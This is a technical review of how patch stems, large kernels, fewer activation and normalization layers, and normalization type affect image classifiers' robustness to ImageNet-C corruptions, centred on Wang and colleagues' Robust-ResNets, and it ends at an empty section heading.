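The gain is about one point of mean corrupted error at both sizes. The ResNet line predicts most of this gain from the rise in clean accuracy alone, giving 0.9 points for the small network and 0.7 for the large one. Going from 7×7 to a view of the whole grid therefore seems to do little for corruption error beyond making the network slightly better in general. The result is more favourable in object detection, where the wavelet layer raised the average precision of a detector based on ConvNeXt-T by 0.6 points on clean photographs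 and 2.4 on corrupted ones.

Finder and colleagues also report error for each corruption type. Error falls on all three noise types in both networks, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, but results on blur are mixed. Zoom blur error falls by 2.2 points in the small network and 2.6 in the large one, while defocus blur error rises by 0.5 points in one network and falls by 0.3 in the other. This suggests that a wide view does not help mainly by recovering outlines after blur, which should improve all four blur types. Contrast error rises in the large network, from 28.1% to 31.8%.

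The wavelet layer had a much larger effect on how much the networks relied on shape. On images whose shape and texture suggest different labels, ConvNeXt-B's decisions matched the shape 24.5% of the time with 7×7 kernels and 35.3% with the wavelet layer. Ding and colleagues also found that RepLKNet relied more on shape with large kernels than with 3×3 kernels. Since corruption error changed by only one point, relying more on shape does not seem to help much against ImageNet-C's corruptions.

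### Occlusion and noise frequency

Chen and colleagues propose that large kernels help a network cope with missing parts of an image. They divided images into 16×16 patches and blacked some out, using a separate network to find the patches that held the main object. With half of the object's information gone, RepLKNet-31B lost 25.1 points of accuracy, ViT-B lost 44.4 and RepLKNet-3B lost 61.8. ImageNet-C has no such occlusion, so this is only indirect evidence about corruption error.

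Their other explanation concerns noise at different spatial frequencies, from coarse blotches to pixel-sized grain. ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy under fine noise and ViT under coarse noise, while RepLKNet-31B lost less than 6 points in every band from 0.1 to 0.8 of the highest frequency. Similar losses across frequencies would be useful against ImageNet-C's noise, which is spread over all frequencies before clipping. But Chen and colleagues report the 3×3 version in only one band, at 0.7 of the highest frequency, where it lost 10.6 points and the original lost 5.0. The 3×3 version was therefore weaker against fairly fine noise, but a single band can't show whether the large kernels made the losses more even across frequencies.

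They tested only these two explanations by replacing the kernel, and the doubt about pretraining data applies to both. They also found that RepLKNet keeps more of its accuracy when some blocks are removed and that its features vary less in the early layers. But they compared it with ViTs and, for the features, also with a ResNet, so other differences between the networks could explain these findings.

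In theory, a wide view doesn't necessarily help against noise. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) analyses a simple task with equal-weight filters and finds that sensitivity to Gaussian noise grows with the effective receptive field. A large kernel, like a large patch, can average out noise, but it can't remove all of the noise's effect because it works on features that have already passed through activations.

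## Does removing activation and normalization layers help?

DeiT-S also has fewer activation and normalization layers than ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues copied this difference by removing some of these layers from convolutional networks. Unlike enlarging patches and kernels, removing these layers doesn't let a feature cover more of the image, so any benefit must have another cause.

| Block | Layers in order |
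|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1×1 convolution to fewer channels, normalization, ReLU; 3×3 convolution, normalization, ReLU; 1×1 convolution to more channels, normalization, skip connection, ReLU |
| DeiT-S | normalization, self-attention, skip connection; normalization, layer to more channels, GELU, layer to fewer channels, skip connection |
| ConvNeXt | 7×7 depthwise convolution, normalization, 1×1 convolution to more channels, GELU, 1×1 convolution to fewer channels, skip connection |

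ResNet-50's 16 blocks contain 48 activation layers and 48 normalization layers, while DeiT-S's 12 blocks contain 12 activation layers and 24 normalization layers. The activation counts exclude the softmax in self-attention, which is also nonlinear, so they slightly understate how nonlinear the transformer is.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* had already shown that a convolutional network can work well with fewer of these layers. Removing all but one GELU from each block raised clean accuracy from 80.6% to 81.3%, and then removing two of the three batch normalizations raised it to 81.4% (averages of three training runs). The paper gives corruption scores only for finished ConvNeXts, so it doesn't show how the removals affected corruption error.

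### Keeping one activation

Wang and colleagues tested removing these layers from their four depthwise networks, with the usual ResNet stem and 3×3 kernels. They first kept all three normalizations and only one of the three activations, trying it in each position. The table shows mean corrupted error, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Block | All three | Only the first | Only the second | Only the third |
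|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 (79.7) | 58.6 (74.8) | 60.5 (73.2) | 50.5 (79.4) |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 (80.0) | 46.4 (80.7) | 48.5 (80.3) | 59.5 (72.5) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 47.9 (79.7) | 65.0 (67.8) | 47.3 (80.1) | 64.4 (68.7) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 49.0 (79.6) | 46.6 (80.7) | 63.3 (70.1) | 65.1 (68.8) |

In every network, the best place for the single activation is directly after the convolution that increases the number of channels. Wang and colleagues state this as a rule, and simple algebra explains most of it. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices that expand an inverted bottleneck's $C$ channels to $4C$ and squeeze them back, and $\phi$ is the activation, then with and without an activation between them the pair computes

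$$W_2\,\phi(W_1x)\qquad\text{or}\qquad W_2W_1x=Wx,$$

where $W$ is a single $C\times C$ matrix. Without the activation, the $8C^2$ weights can do no more than $C^2$ weights could, and the wide middle is wasted. A batch normalization between the two doesn't prevent this, since after training it merges into the neighbouring weights, as in re-parameterization.

The two layers collapse in this way when the depthwise convolution comes first and the activation is in first or third place, and when the depthwise convolution comes last and the activation is in second or third place. These four settings have the lowest clean accuracies in the table, between 67.8% and 70.1%. In the plain inverted bottleneck, the depthwise convolution sits between the two 1×1 convolutions, so they don't reduce to one matrix even without an activation. The lowest clean accuracy for this block is a little higher, at 72.5%.

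In the depthwise bottleneck, the first two activations act on the narrow middle, which has fewer channels, and the third acts on the full set. If each block has only one activation, it probably needs to be where it can act on the most features.

The bad positions hurt classification in general. Compared with the original blocks, they add 1.4 to 1.7 points of corruption error for each point of clean accuracy they lose. These results show how easily a removal can ruin a network, but they aren't evidence that activations have any special connection with noise or blur.

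The good positions don't show a benefit beyond clean accuracy either. From clean accuracy alone, the line through Bai and colleagues' three ResNets predicts changes in corruption error of +0.7, −1.7, −0.9 and −2.6 points for the four networks, in the table's order. The actual changes are +0.4, −1.3, −0.6 and −2.4. Removing activations seems to make the inverted networks slightly more accurate on clean images, and their corruption error falls about as much as that gain predicts.

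Using fewer ReLUs could plausibly have lowered corruption error by more than the line predicts, because ReLU keeps noise from fully cancelling in later averages. It did not, which suggests that having fewer ReLUs does not help much with noise.

### Keeping one normalization

Wang and colleagues then kept the best activation position for each block and removed two of the three batch normalizations. They didn't publish results for removing only normalizations, because this brought no improvement in preliminary experiments. The first column of figures below is for networks with one activation and all three normalizations per block, and the other columns are for networks with one of each. An asterisk marks scores that appear for two different networks.

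| Block | All three | Only the first | Only the second | Only the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.5 (79.4) | 49.3 (79.4) | 49.5 (79.5) | 50.7 (79.3) |
| Inverted bottleneck | 46.4 (80.7) | 47.0 (80.4)* | 49.3 (80.0) | 46.8 (80.1)* |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 47.3 (80.1) | 45.0 (80.5) | 47.0 (80.4)* | 46.8 (80.1)* |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 46.6 (80.7) | 46.4 (80.5) | 46.1 (80.7) | 46.5 (80.8) |

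Position matters much less for normalization layers than for activations. The largest difference within a row is 2.5 points, and no choice lowers clean accuracy much.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the normalization after the first convolution, which they say always gives the best robustness. On ImageNet-C, it gives the lowest error in only two of the four networks. On Stylized-ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it gives the best score in nine of twelve comparisons.

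The suspected copying error from the kernel comparison weakens the rule further. The inverted bottleneck with only its first normalization has the same five scores as the depthwise-first block with only its second. The two blocks also share all five scores when each keeps only its third normalization, so at least one row in each pair is probably wrong. The duplicates remain in the March 2023 revision of Wang and colleagues' ICLR 2023 paper.

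Without the doubtful rows, only the depthwise bottleneck and the depthwise-last block allow a full comparison of positions. In those two, the first and second positions differ by 0.2 and 0.3 points, in opposite directions, which is far too little to establish a rule.

It is also hard to say why the first position should be special, because the first convolution's function varies between blocks. It reduces the channels in the depthwise bottleneck, expands them in two of the inverted networks, and mixes neighbouring positions in the fourth network. Early normalization may help by keeping the scale of the activation's inputs steady, but in the depthwise-last block, where the activation follows the first convolution, moving the normalization to the end of the block raises the error by only 0.1 points.

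Batch normalization relies on statistics from clean images, so removing it has a more direct link to corruption than removing activations. This explanation partly fits the averages, since going from three normalizations to one lowers average corruption error by 0.8 points and leaves average clean accuracy unchanged. However, most of the improvement comes from the depthwise-first block, whose error falls by 2.3 points, while the inverted bottleneck's error rises by 0.6 points. Removing normalizations alone also didn't help, which suggests that shifted statistics are not the main problem.

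### How large is the combined gain?

Mean corrupted error is lower in all four networks when the blocks have one activation and only the first normalization than with the original blocks. The differences are 0.8, 0.7, 2.9 and 2.6 points, in the tables' order, and Wang and colleagues use the network with the largest one as their example in the text. The first two differences are small enough to be chance, since every figure comes from a single run. The second also depends on one of the duplicated rows.

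Corruption error falls by 1.75 points on average, which closes less than a third of the gap to DeiT-S. Clean accuracy rises by 0.45 points on average, which corresponds to a 1.1-point fall in corruption error on the ResNet line. Better classification therefore doesn't explain about 0.7 points of the fall, far less than for the 16×16 patch stem.

Wang and colleagues also seem to have chosen the positions using the same test scores they report as results. This probably inflates the gain only slightly. The best position for the activation is usually obvious, because the alternatives are 8 to 18 points worse in three of the four networks. If the three normalization positions were really equal, picking the one with the best average over four networks would make that average look better by about a quarter of a point at most, judging by the variation between runs of the finished Robust-ResNets.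 A bigger limitation is that they tried only blocks with three activations or one, so two might work just as well.

Removing activation and normalization layers helps more with renditions than with corruptions. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises by 3.4 points on average, more than the 2.4-point gain from 16×16 patches. Removing a few normalization layers also sped up training by as much as 23%.

### Results from other groups

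*A ConvNet for the 2020s* provides some independent support for the clean-accuracy gain. Its ConvNeXt block closely resembles the depthwise-first block, and the two removals together raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points in both networks. Almost all of ConvNeXt's gain came from removing activations, while each removal contributed half of the gain in Wang and colleagues' network.

The results differ under adversarial training. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed one or two layers of each kind from ResNet-50's blocks, trained every version for 15 epochs with a fast form of adversarial training, and tested it against attacks of up to 4/255 per pixel. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then on attacked images.

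| Layers kept in each block | When removing activations | When removing normalizations |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.1 / 30.4 | 56.1 / 30.4 |
| Second and third | 54.8 / 30.3 | 56.2 / 31.6 |
| First and third | 53.9 / 29.6 | 56.0 / 31.3 |
| First and second | 51.5 / 27.1 | 54.2 / 29.6 |
| Only the third | 51.0 / 28.2 | 54.5 / 30.1 |
| Only the second | 47.2 / 24.1 | 54.6 / 30.1 |
| Only the first | 44.2 / 22.2 | 54.4 / 29.7 |

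Removing activations hurts in every case, and Peng and colleagues advise against it. This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' results than it seems to, because ResNet-50's block has a narrow middle, and removing activations didn't help in the only block of that kind that Wang and colleagues tested. Both groups also found that a single activation works best after the third convolution, which expands the channels. Keeping only that activation lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points in ordinary training but by 5.1 points in adversarial training. Learning to classify attacked images may require a more flexible network, and each removed activation makes the network less flexible.

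The two groups have almost opposite preferences for normalization. Removing only the first normalization raised accuracy under attack by 1.2 points, while keeping only the first, as Wang and colleagues recommend, lowered it by 0.7. In Peng and colleagues' final design, removing the first normalization added 0.4 points on top of the other changes. Replacing the ReLU activation function with SiLU, a smooth alternative, had a larger effect, raising ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 3.6 points. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the group's next paper, recommends smooth activations but makes no recommendation about the number of activation or normalization layers.

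Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested removing some activation and normalization layers from an inverted bottleneck, as one step in turning a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt. They used a short form of adversarial training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. After the removal, accuracy under such attacks fell from 33.3% to 31.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 66.0% to 64.6%. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which training did not include, rose from 28.9% to 37.0%.

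The fall of 1.8 points under the familiar attack is uncertain because Croce and Hein tested on only 1,000 images. The rise under ℓ2 attacks is too large to dismiss, but it mostly restores what the network lost in the previous step, when switching to inverted bottlenecks lowered that score from 39.3% to 28.9%. Croce and Hein removed both kinds of layer at once, so it's unclear which removal was responsible.

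Layer order also matters in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that putting activations before the convolutions worked better than putting them after. The block it recommends keeps ReLU and batch normalization.

The closest independent test on corrupted images is in *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022), which uses CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corruptions like ImageNet-C's. Networks without normalization did better on the corrupted images than networks with batch, layer or instance normalization, although the normalized networks did well on clean images. This supports the idea that normalization can hurt performance on corrupted images. But unlike Wang and colleagues' networks, these were trained without augmentation, and removing every normalization layer is a bigger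 change than removing two of three. Results on CIFAR-10-C can also reverse on ImageNet-C. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, instance normalization beat ordinary batch normalization on CIFAR-10-C but came last on ImageNet-C.

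## How much does each change add when all three are combined?

Wang and colleagues' finished Robust-ResNets combine a 16×16 patch stem, 11×11 kernels (7×7 in the plain inverted bottleneck) and blocks with one activation and one normalization layer. Each change helped when they tested it separately, but the separate gains can't be added together because two changes may provide the same benefit. Removing one change at a time from the finished network better shows how much each adds to the other two. Wang and colleagues don't present their results this way, but their appendix has a table for each pair of changes, which is enough to make the comparison.

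### Leaving out one change

The table shows mean corrupted error, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Block | No changes | All three | Without patch stem | Without layer removal | Without large kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 50.1 (79.7) | 42.3 (79.4) | 45.2 (80.4) | 42.5 (79.0) | 43.0 (78.7) |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 (80.0) | 42.1 (79.0) | 46.7 (80.8) | 41.1 (79.2) | 41.7 (79.3) |
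| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 47.9 (79.7) | 40.9 (79.2) | 42.9 (81.4) | 43.7 (78.0) | 41.5 (79.1) |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 49.0 (79.6) | 41.6 (79.9) | 43.6 (81.3) | 43.7 (78.1) | 40.7 (79.7) |
| Average | 48.7 (79.8) | 41.7 (79.4) | 44.6 (81.0) | 42.8 (78.6) | 41.7 (79.2) |

Together, the three changes lower the error by 7.0 points on average. Without the patch stem, the error is 2.9 points higher than with all three. It is 1.0 point higher without the layer removal and, on average, no higher without the large kernels. These increases add up to 3.9 points, so the remaining gain of about 3 points is one that more than one of the changes can provide.

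Combining all three changes gives lower error than the patch stem or the layer removal alone, but two changes sometimes do better than three. Wang and colleagues write that the changes work even better together, but the full design has the lowest error in only two of the four blocks. Of the other two, the plain inverted bottleneck does best with its extra activation and normalization layers left in, and the depthwise-last block does best with 3×3 kernels.

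### Why large kernels add nothing here

The overlap is mainly between the gains from larger kernels and the patch stem. Once the extra layers are removed, larger kernels lower corruption error by 2.3 points with a ResNet stem but make no difference with 16×16 patches. The patch stem lowers error by 5.2 points with 3×3 kernels and by 2.9 points with larger ones.

Large patches and large kernels are more likely to share a benefit from early mixing than from a wider view. Both combine many pixels near the start of the network, and once the stem has averaged out much of the noise, a large kernel has less left to remove. Large patches widen the view as much as large kernels do only early in the network, because from the third stage on the patch stem and the ResNet stem lead to the same grid. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* provides an equal-weights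 model that can estimate the final view if each layer's spread is multiplied by the width of its grid cells in pixels. With ResNet-50's block counts (3, 4, 6 and 3), the standard deviation of influence is about 57 pixels for a ResNet stem with 3×3 kernels, 65 for patches with 3×3 kernels, and 222 for a ResNet stem with 11×11 kernels. Wang and colleagues' networks have different block counts, and the model ignores skip connections, which narrow the effective field. Still, the patch stem barely widens the final view, yet it lowers corruption error more than large kernels do.

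Poor training may also hide some of the large kernels' benefit. When Wang and colleagues trained the full designs with parallel small kernels, the average error was 40.7%, one point lower than without large kernels. Average clean accuracy was also half a point higher, which, based on the ResNet line, is enough to explain the whole difference. They didn't try parallel small kernels in the 3×3 networks, so the gain might come from the training method alone.

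### Which differences could be luck?

Wang and colleagues trained each full design three times from different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, in per cent.

| Block | Clean accuracy | Mean corrupted error | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise bottleneck | 79.3 ± 0.1 | 41.7 ± 0.6 | 19.2 ± 0.6 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 79.2 ± 0.2 | 41.9 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.6 |
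| Inverted, depthwise convolution first | 79.3 ± 0.1 | 41.2 ± 0.4 | 19.6 ± 0.4 |
| Inverted, depthwise convolution last | 79.7 ± 0.1 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 19.5 ± 0.2 |

Pooling the four blocks gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for mean corrupted error. Each design with one change left out has only one run, so its variation is unknown. If it is similar, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.55 points, and a difference of less than about 1.1 points in either direction in a single block could easily be due to chance. All four kernel differences (+0.7, −0.4, +0.6 and −0.9) are within this range, as is the effect of layer removal in the depthwise bottleneck and the plain inverted bottleneck.

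Averaging over four blocks halves the standard deviation, to 0.27 points. The stem's 2.9-point effect is far larger than that. The 1.0-point effect of removing layers is also unlikely to be due to chance for these four blocks, but it comes entirely from two of them, so a fifth kind of block might gain nothing. The average effect of large kernels could be half a point in either direction.

The true variation may be larger, since three runs per network give only a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their filter-replacement method using eight random seeds. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Replacing filters may add variation that ordinary training doesn't have. If Wang and colleagues' networks varied this much, the average effect of layer removal would be hard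 to distinguish from random variation, but the stem's average effect would still be about four standard deviations from zero.

Networks trained with identical settings can have nearly the same accuracy on clean images but differ more on altered ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) analyses 1,000 ResNet-18s trained this way. After correcting for the limited size of the test sets, it estimates that accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.03 points on clean images and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch.

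Results on a single corruption type can vary even more between runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on 50 ResNet-50s that differ only in their seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy is 0.1 points on clean images, but at severity 5 it is 0.3 points for brightness, 0.7 for motion blur, 0.8 for contrast and 2.4 for pixelation. Averaging over 15 types smooths out some of this variation, so it takes more runs to find out which corruptions a design change helps with than to measure its effect on the average.

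### The price in clean accuracy

With all three changes, clean accuracy is 0.4 points lower on average than with none. The difference ranges from a loss of 1.0 point in the plain inverted bottleneck to a gain of 0.3 in the depthwise-last block. The patch stem causes the loss. The other two changes alone bring average clean accuracy to 81.0%, though three of the four networks with only those two changes use slightly more computation than the full designs (4.9 to 5.0 billion operations per image, against 4.4 to 4.6).

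Adding the stem to the other two changes therefore raises error by 1.6 points on clean images and lowers it by 2.9 points on corrupted ones. It reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 36% of the images are corrupted, assuming ImageNet-C's mix of corruptions. This threshold is higher than the quarter needed when the stem is the only change, because the large kernels already provide part of the stem's benefit.

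The three changes differ much more in their effect on effective robustness. The last column of this table shows how many points each error is below the line through Bai and colleagues' three ResNets. The first six rows are averages over the four blocks.

| Design | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corrupted error (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 79.8 | 48.7 | −2.1 |
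| Patch stem only | 78.1 | 43.6 | 6.9 |
| All three | 79.4 | 41.7 | 5.7 |
| Without patch stem | 81.0 | 44.6 | −1.0 |
| Without layer removal | 78.6 | 42.8 | 6.6 |
| Without large kernels | 79.2 | 41.7 | 6.1 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 41.6 | −0.6 |

By this measure, the patch stem provides all of the gain. Adding the other two changes to it raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points, which recovers most of the clean accuracy lost by adding the stem. Corruption error also falls by 1.9 points, but the line predicts a fall of 3.1 points for that rise in clean accuracy.

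A design change could raise effective robustness while making the network worse on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the raw change in accuracy on the altered images, and regard a design change as useful if it improves both measures. In the finished networks, only the patch stem clearly improves both. Taori and colleagues also warn that the baseline may depend on the architecture. Wang and colleagues' unchanged networks already fall 2.1 points below the line, so the differences between their designs are more trustworthy than any one design's distance from the line.

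### Do the finished networks beat DeiT-S?

In single runs, the four full designs have 0.5 to 1.9 points less corruption error than DeiT-S. Averaged over three runs, which is a fairer comparison, their lead is 0.9 to 1.6 points, with slightly lower clean accuracy in every block. Wang and colleagues' code page lists DeiT-S as an official checkpoint, so all four comparisons depend on one training run of the transformer. If DeiT-S varies about as much as the Robust-ResNets, the average lead of 1.2 points is probably real.

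ConvNeXt-T has the same corruption error as the average Robust-ResNet and needs about as much computation, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher. Wang and colleagues rightly point out that their networks do about as well as ConvNeXt-T or better on altered images, but ConvNeXt-T is usually the better choice. Its corruption error is about what the ResNet line predicts from its clean accuracy, whereas the Robust-ResNets have much lower corruption error than the line predicts from theirs. Training recipes may explain part of this difference.

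### Large kernels still help when textures change

Wang and colleagues tested the same networks on three other sets of altered images. This table shows the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, when one change is left out of the full design.

| Change left out | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem | −5.3 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Layer removal | −0.7 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
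| Large kernels | −1.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

On Stylized-ImageNet, leaving out the large kernels lowers accuracy in all four blocks, by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The average loss is about five times the standard deviation estimated from the repeated runs. So large kernels do help the finished networks with replaced textures, but not with ImageNet-C's corruptions. This fits the finding that a wider view makes networks rely more on shape.

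### ImageNet-A and small objects

The Robust-ResNets are clearly worse than DeiT-S on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNets misclassify. The table shows accuracy in per cent at two input sizes.

| Network | 224×224 pixels | 320×320 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| DeiT-S | 19.9 | 23.6 |
| Robust-ResNet, depthwise bottleneck | 12.3 | 19.9 |
| Robust-ResNet, inverted bottleneck | 11.8 | 22.3 |
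| Robust-ResNet, depthwise convolution first | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust-ResNet, depthwise convolution last | 14.0 | 21.2 |

With larger images, the average gap between the Robust-ResNets and DeiT-S shrinks from 7.3 to 3.0 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that enlarging the images helps because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small. Both kinds of model start from 16×16 patches, but the Robust-ResNets could be more sensitive to object size because they shrink the grid to 7×7 before the final classification, which leaves fewer cells for a small object. DeiT-S keeps a 14×14 grid.

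Other work supports the idea that framing matters on this test. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) enlarged each ImageNet-A image and kept only its centre, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. But cropping also removes background, and in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the difficulty to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. The object detectors they built on top of ordinary classifiers were much more accurate than the classifiers alone, reaching up to 53.95%.

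Wang and colleagues' test enlarges objects without removing the background, so it is a better test of the small-object explanation, but it still isn't conclusive. ResNet-50 gains 8.5 points from the larger input, slightly more than the Robust-ResNets' average of 8.0, so the benefit has little to do with the three changes. DeiT-S may also gain less because its position codes were learned for a 14×14 grid and have to be stretched to 20×20. Wang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy at 320×320 pixels, which would show how much of each gain is specific to ImageNet-A.

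### What a full replication would have to run

Testing every combination of the three changes requires eight designs, or 32 networks across the four blocks. Wang and colleagues give exact scores for seven of the designs and show the eighth, large kernels alone, only in a plot. Training each network with three seeds would take 96 runs of 300 epochs each. If the standard deviation were 0.4 points, this would be enough to detect an average effect of half a point about four times out of five. If it were 1.0 point, as in Yang and colleagues' runs, detecting the same effect equally often would take about 16 seeds per network.

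The replication should use the same kernel size in all four blocks, match computation more closely, and train DeiT-S in the same pipeline with the same number of seeds. It should choose the positions of the remaining activation and normalization layers without using the test scores. To test whether large kernels are poorly trained, it would also need parallel branches in both the large-kernel and the 3×3 networks.

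Testing large kernels behind a convolutional stem that produces the same 14×14 grid without patches would help explain the overlap. If the kernels lowered corruption error there, the coarse grid could not explain why they are redundant with patches, and noise averaging in the patches would be the likelier reason. Measuring error separately for each corruption type would further test that explanation, since averaging should matter most for noise. This needs no new training for the four full designs, because Wang and colleagues have released the weights.

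## Does the type of normalization matter?

Wang and colleagues changed the number of normalization layers in a block but kept batch normalization in all their networks. DeiT-S and ConvNeXt use layer normalization. The type of normalization could affect corruption error because, of these two, only batch normalization relies on stored statistics from clean images.

### What each type averages over

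Write $x_{ncp}$ for the value of channel $c$ at position $p$ in image $n$. All the common types rescale it in the same way:

$$y_{ncp}=\gamma_c\,\frac{x_{ncp}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c .$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The types differ in which values enter the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. With $N$ images in a batch, $P$ positions, and $C$ channels split into $G$ groups, the means are

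$$\mu^{\text{batch}}_{c}=\frac{1}{NP}\sum_{n,p}x_{ncp},\qquad
\mu^{\text{layer}}_{np}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}x_{ncp},\qquad
\mu^{\text{group}}_{ng}=\frac{G}{CP}\sum_{p}\sum_{c\in g}x_{ncp}.$$

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean over the same values. *Group Normalization* (2018) and *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) define layer normalization over all channels and positions of an image. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt compute it separately at each position, as in the formula above. Instance normalization is group normalization with one channel per group.

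The table counts the values behind each mean for a batch of 32 images, a 56×56 grid and 256 channels in 32 groups.

| Type | Values that share a mean | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | one channel, all positions, all images | 100,352 |
| Layer | all channels at one position of one image | 256 |
| Group | eight channels, all positions of one image | 25,088 |
| Instance | one channel, all positions of one image | 3,136 |

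Batch normalization uses statistics from the current batch only during training. At test time it uses stored averages, so a prediction does not depend on which other images are in the batch. The other types always compute their statistics from the image itself.

### An image with half the contrast

Suppose a filter that detects edges outputs 0 at four positions and 10 at a fifth, where there is an edge. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4. Assume the stored statistics are the same, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=-1$, and a ReLU follows the normalization. A corruption halves the image's contrast, which is slightly milder than ImageNet-C's mildest contrast setting. The filter's output at the edge falls to 5, and the image's own mean and standard deviation fall to 1 and 2.

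| Image and statistics | Background, rescaled | Edge, rescaled | Edge after shift and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Half contrast, stored statistics | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half contrast, its own statistics | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

With stored statistics, the edge disappears after the ReLU. With the image's own statistics, the corruption has no effect at all.

Layer and group normalization cancel the change just as completely if the values halve in every channel they average over. But a contrast corruption pulls pixels towards the image's mean, so a filter that measures average brightness keeps roughly the same output. If that filter's channel has the value 6 at all five positions and shares a group with the edge channel, the gap between edge and background after rescaling is 2.89 on the clean image. At half contrast, the gap is 1.74 with the group's statistics from the corrupted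 image and 1.44 with those from the clean image, so normalizing with the corrupted image's statistics leaves most of the damage.

Noise is harder for normalization to correct. If a feature's signal has standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $t$, rescaling by the feature's own statistics leaves the signal with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$. The next layer receives values of the usual size, but the signal accounts for less of their variance.

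### Replacing stale statistics

A direct way to measure the harm from stored statistics is to replace them with statistics from corrupted images and leave the learned weights unchanged. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reports that 32 unlabelled images of each corruption and severity were enough to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7% and reduce its mCE from 76.7 to 64.9. The improvement required replacing both the mean and the variance. Replacing only the mean lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 37.2%, and replacing only the variance lowered it to 34.2%.

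Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tried the same idea on 25 pretrained networks and improved all of them, typically by about 10 points of mCE. With all 50,000 images of a corruption and severity available, ResNet-50's mCE fell to 62.2 and its accuracy rose to 50.7%. It had lost 36.9 points of accuracy to corruption, so new statistics recovered 31% of the loss. For small batches, they blended the stored statistics (subscript $s$) with those of $n$ test images (subscript $t$):

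$$\bar\mu=\frac{K}{K+n}\mu_s+\frac{n}{K+n}\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{K}{K+n}\sigma_s^2+\frac{n}{K+n}\sigma_t^2 .$$

With $K=16$, a single test image contributes only 1/17 of each statistic, yet ResNet-50's mCE fell to 71.4. Without blending, it took about eight images to beat the stored statistics. Using test-image statistics also helped a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, lowering its mCE from 65.3 to 51.0.

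Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the normalization statistics for every test batch and reached an mCE of 60.28 with ResNet-50. When they reused the statistics from the first batch of each corruption for later batches, performance fell only slightly. The statistics therefore need to fit the corruption but not the particular images in each batch.

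*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) gives results for single corruption types at medium severity, with 1,000 images for re-estimation. The ResNet-50 in these tests had a clean error of 23.4%.

| Corruption | Error, clean statistics (%) | Error, re-estimated (%) | Share of the added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 40.8 | 33.1 | 44% |
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 | 52.5 | 29% |
| JPEG compression | 40.4 | 36.7 | 22% |

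Contrast benefits most in relative terms, as the worked example suggests. In the reverse experiment, the network classified clean images using statistics from contrast-corrupted images, and its error rose from 23.4% to 39.7%, almost as high as on the corrupted images themselves. Because the clean images were undamaged, the mismatched statistics alone caused the extra errors.

### When new statistics don't help

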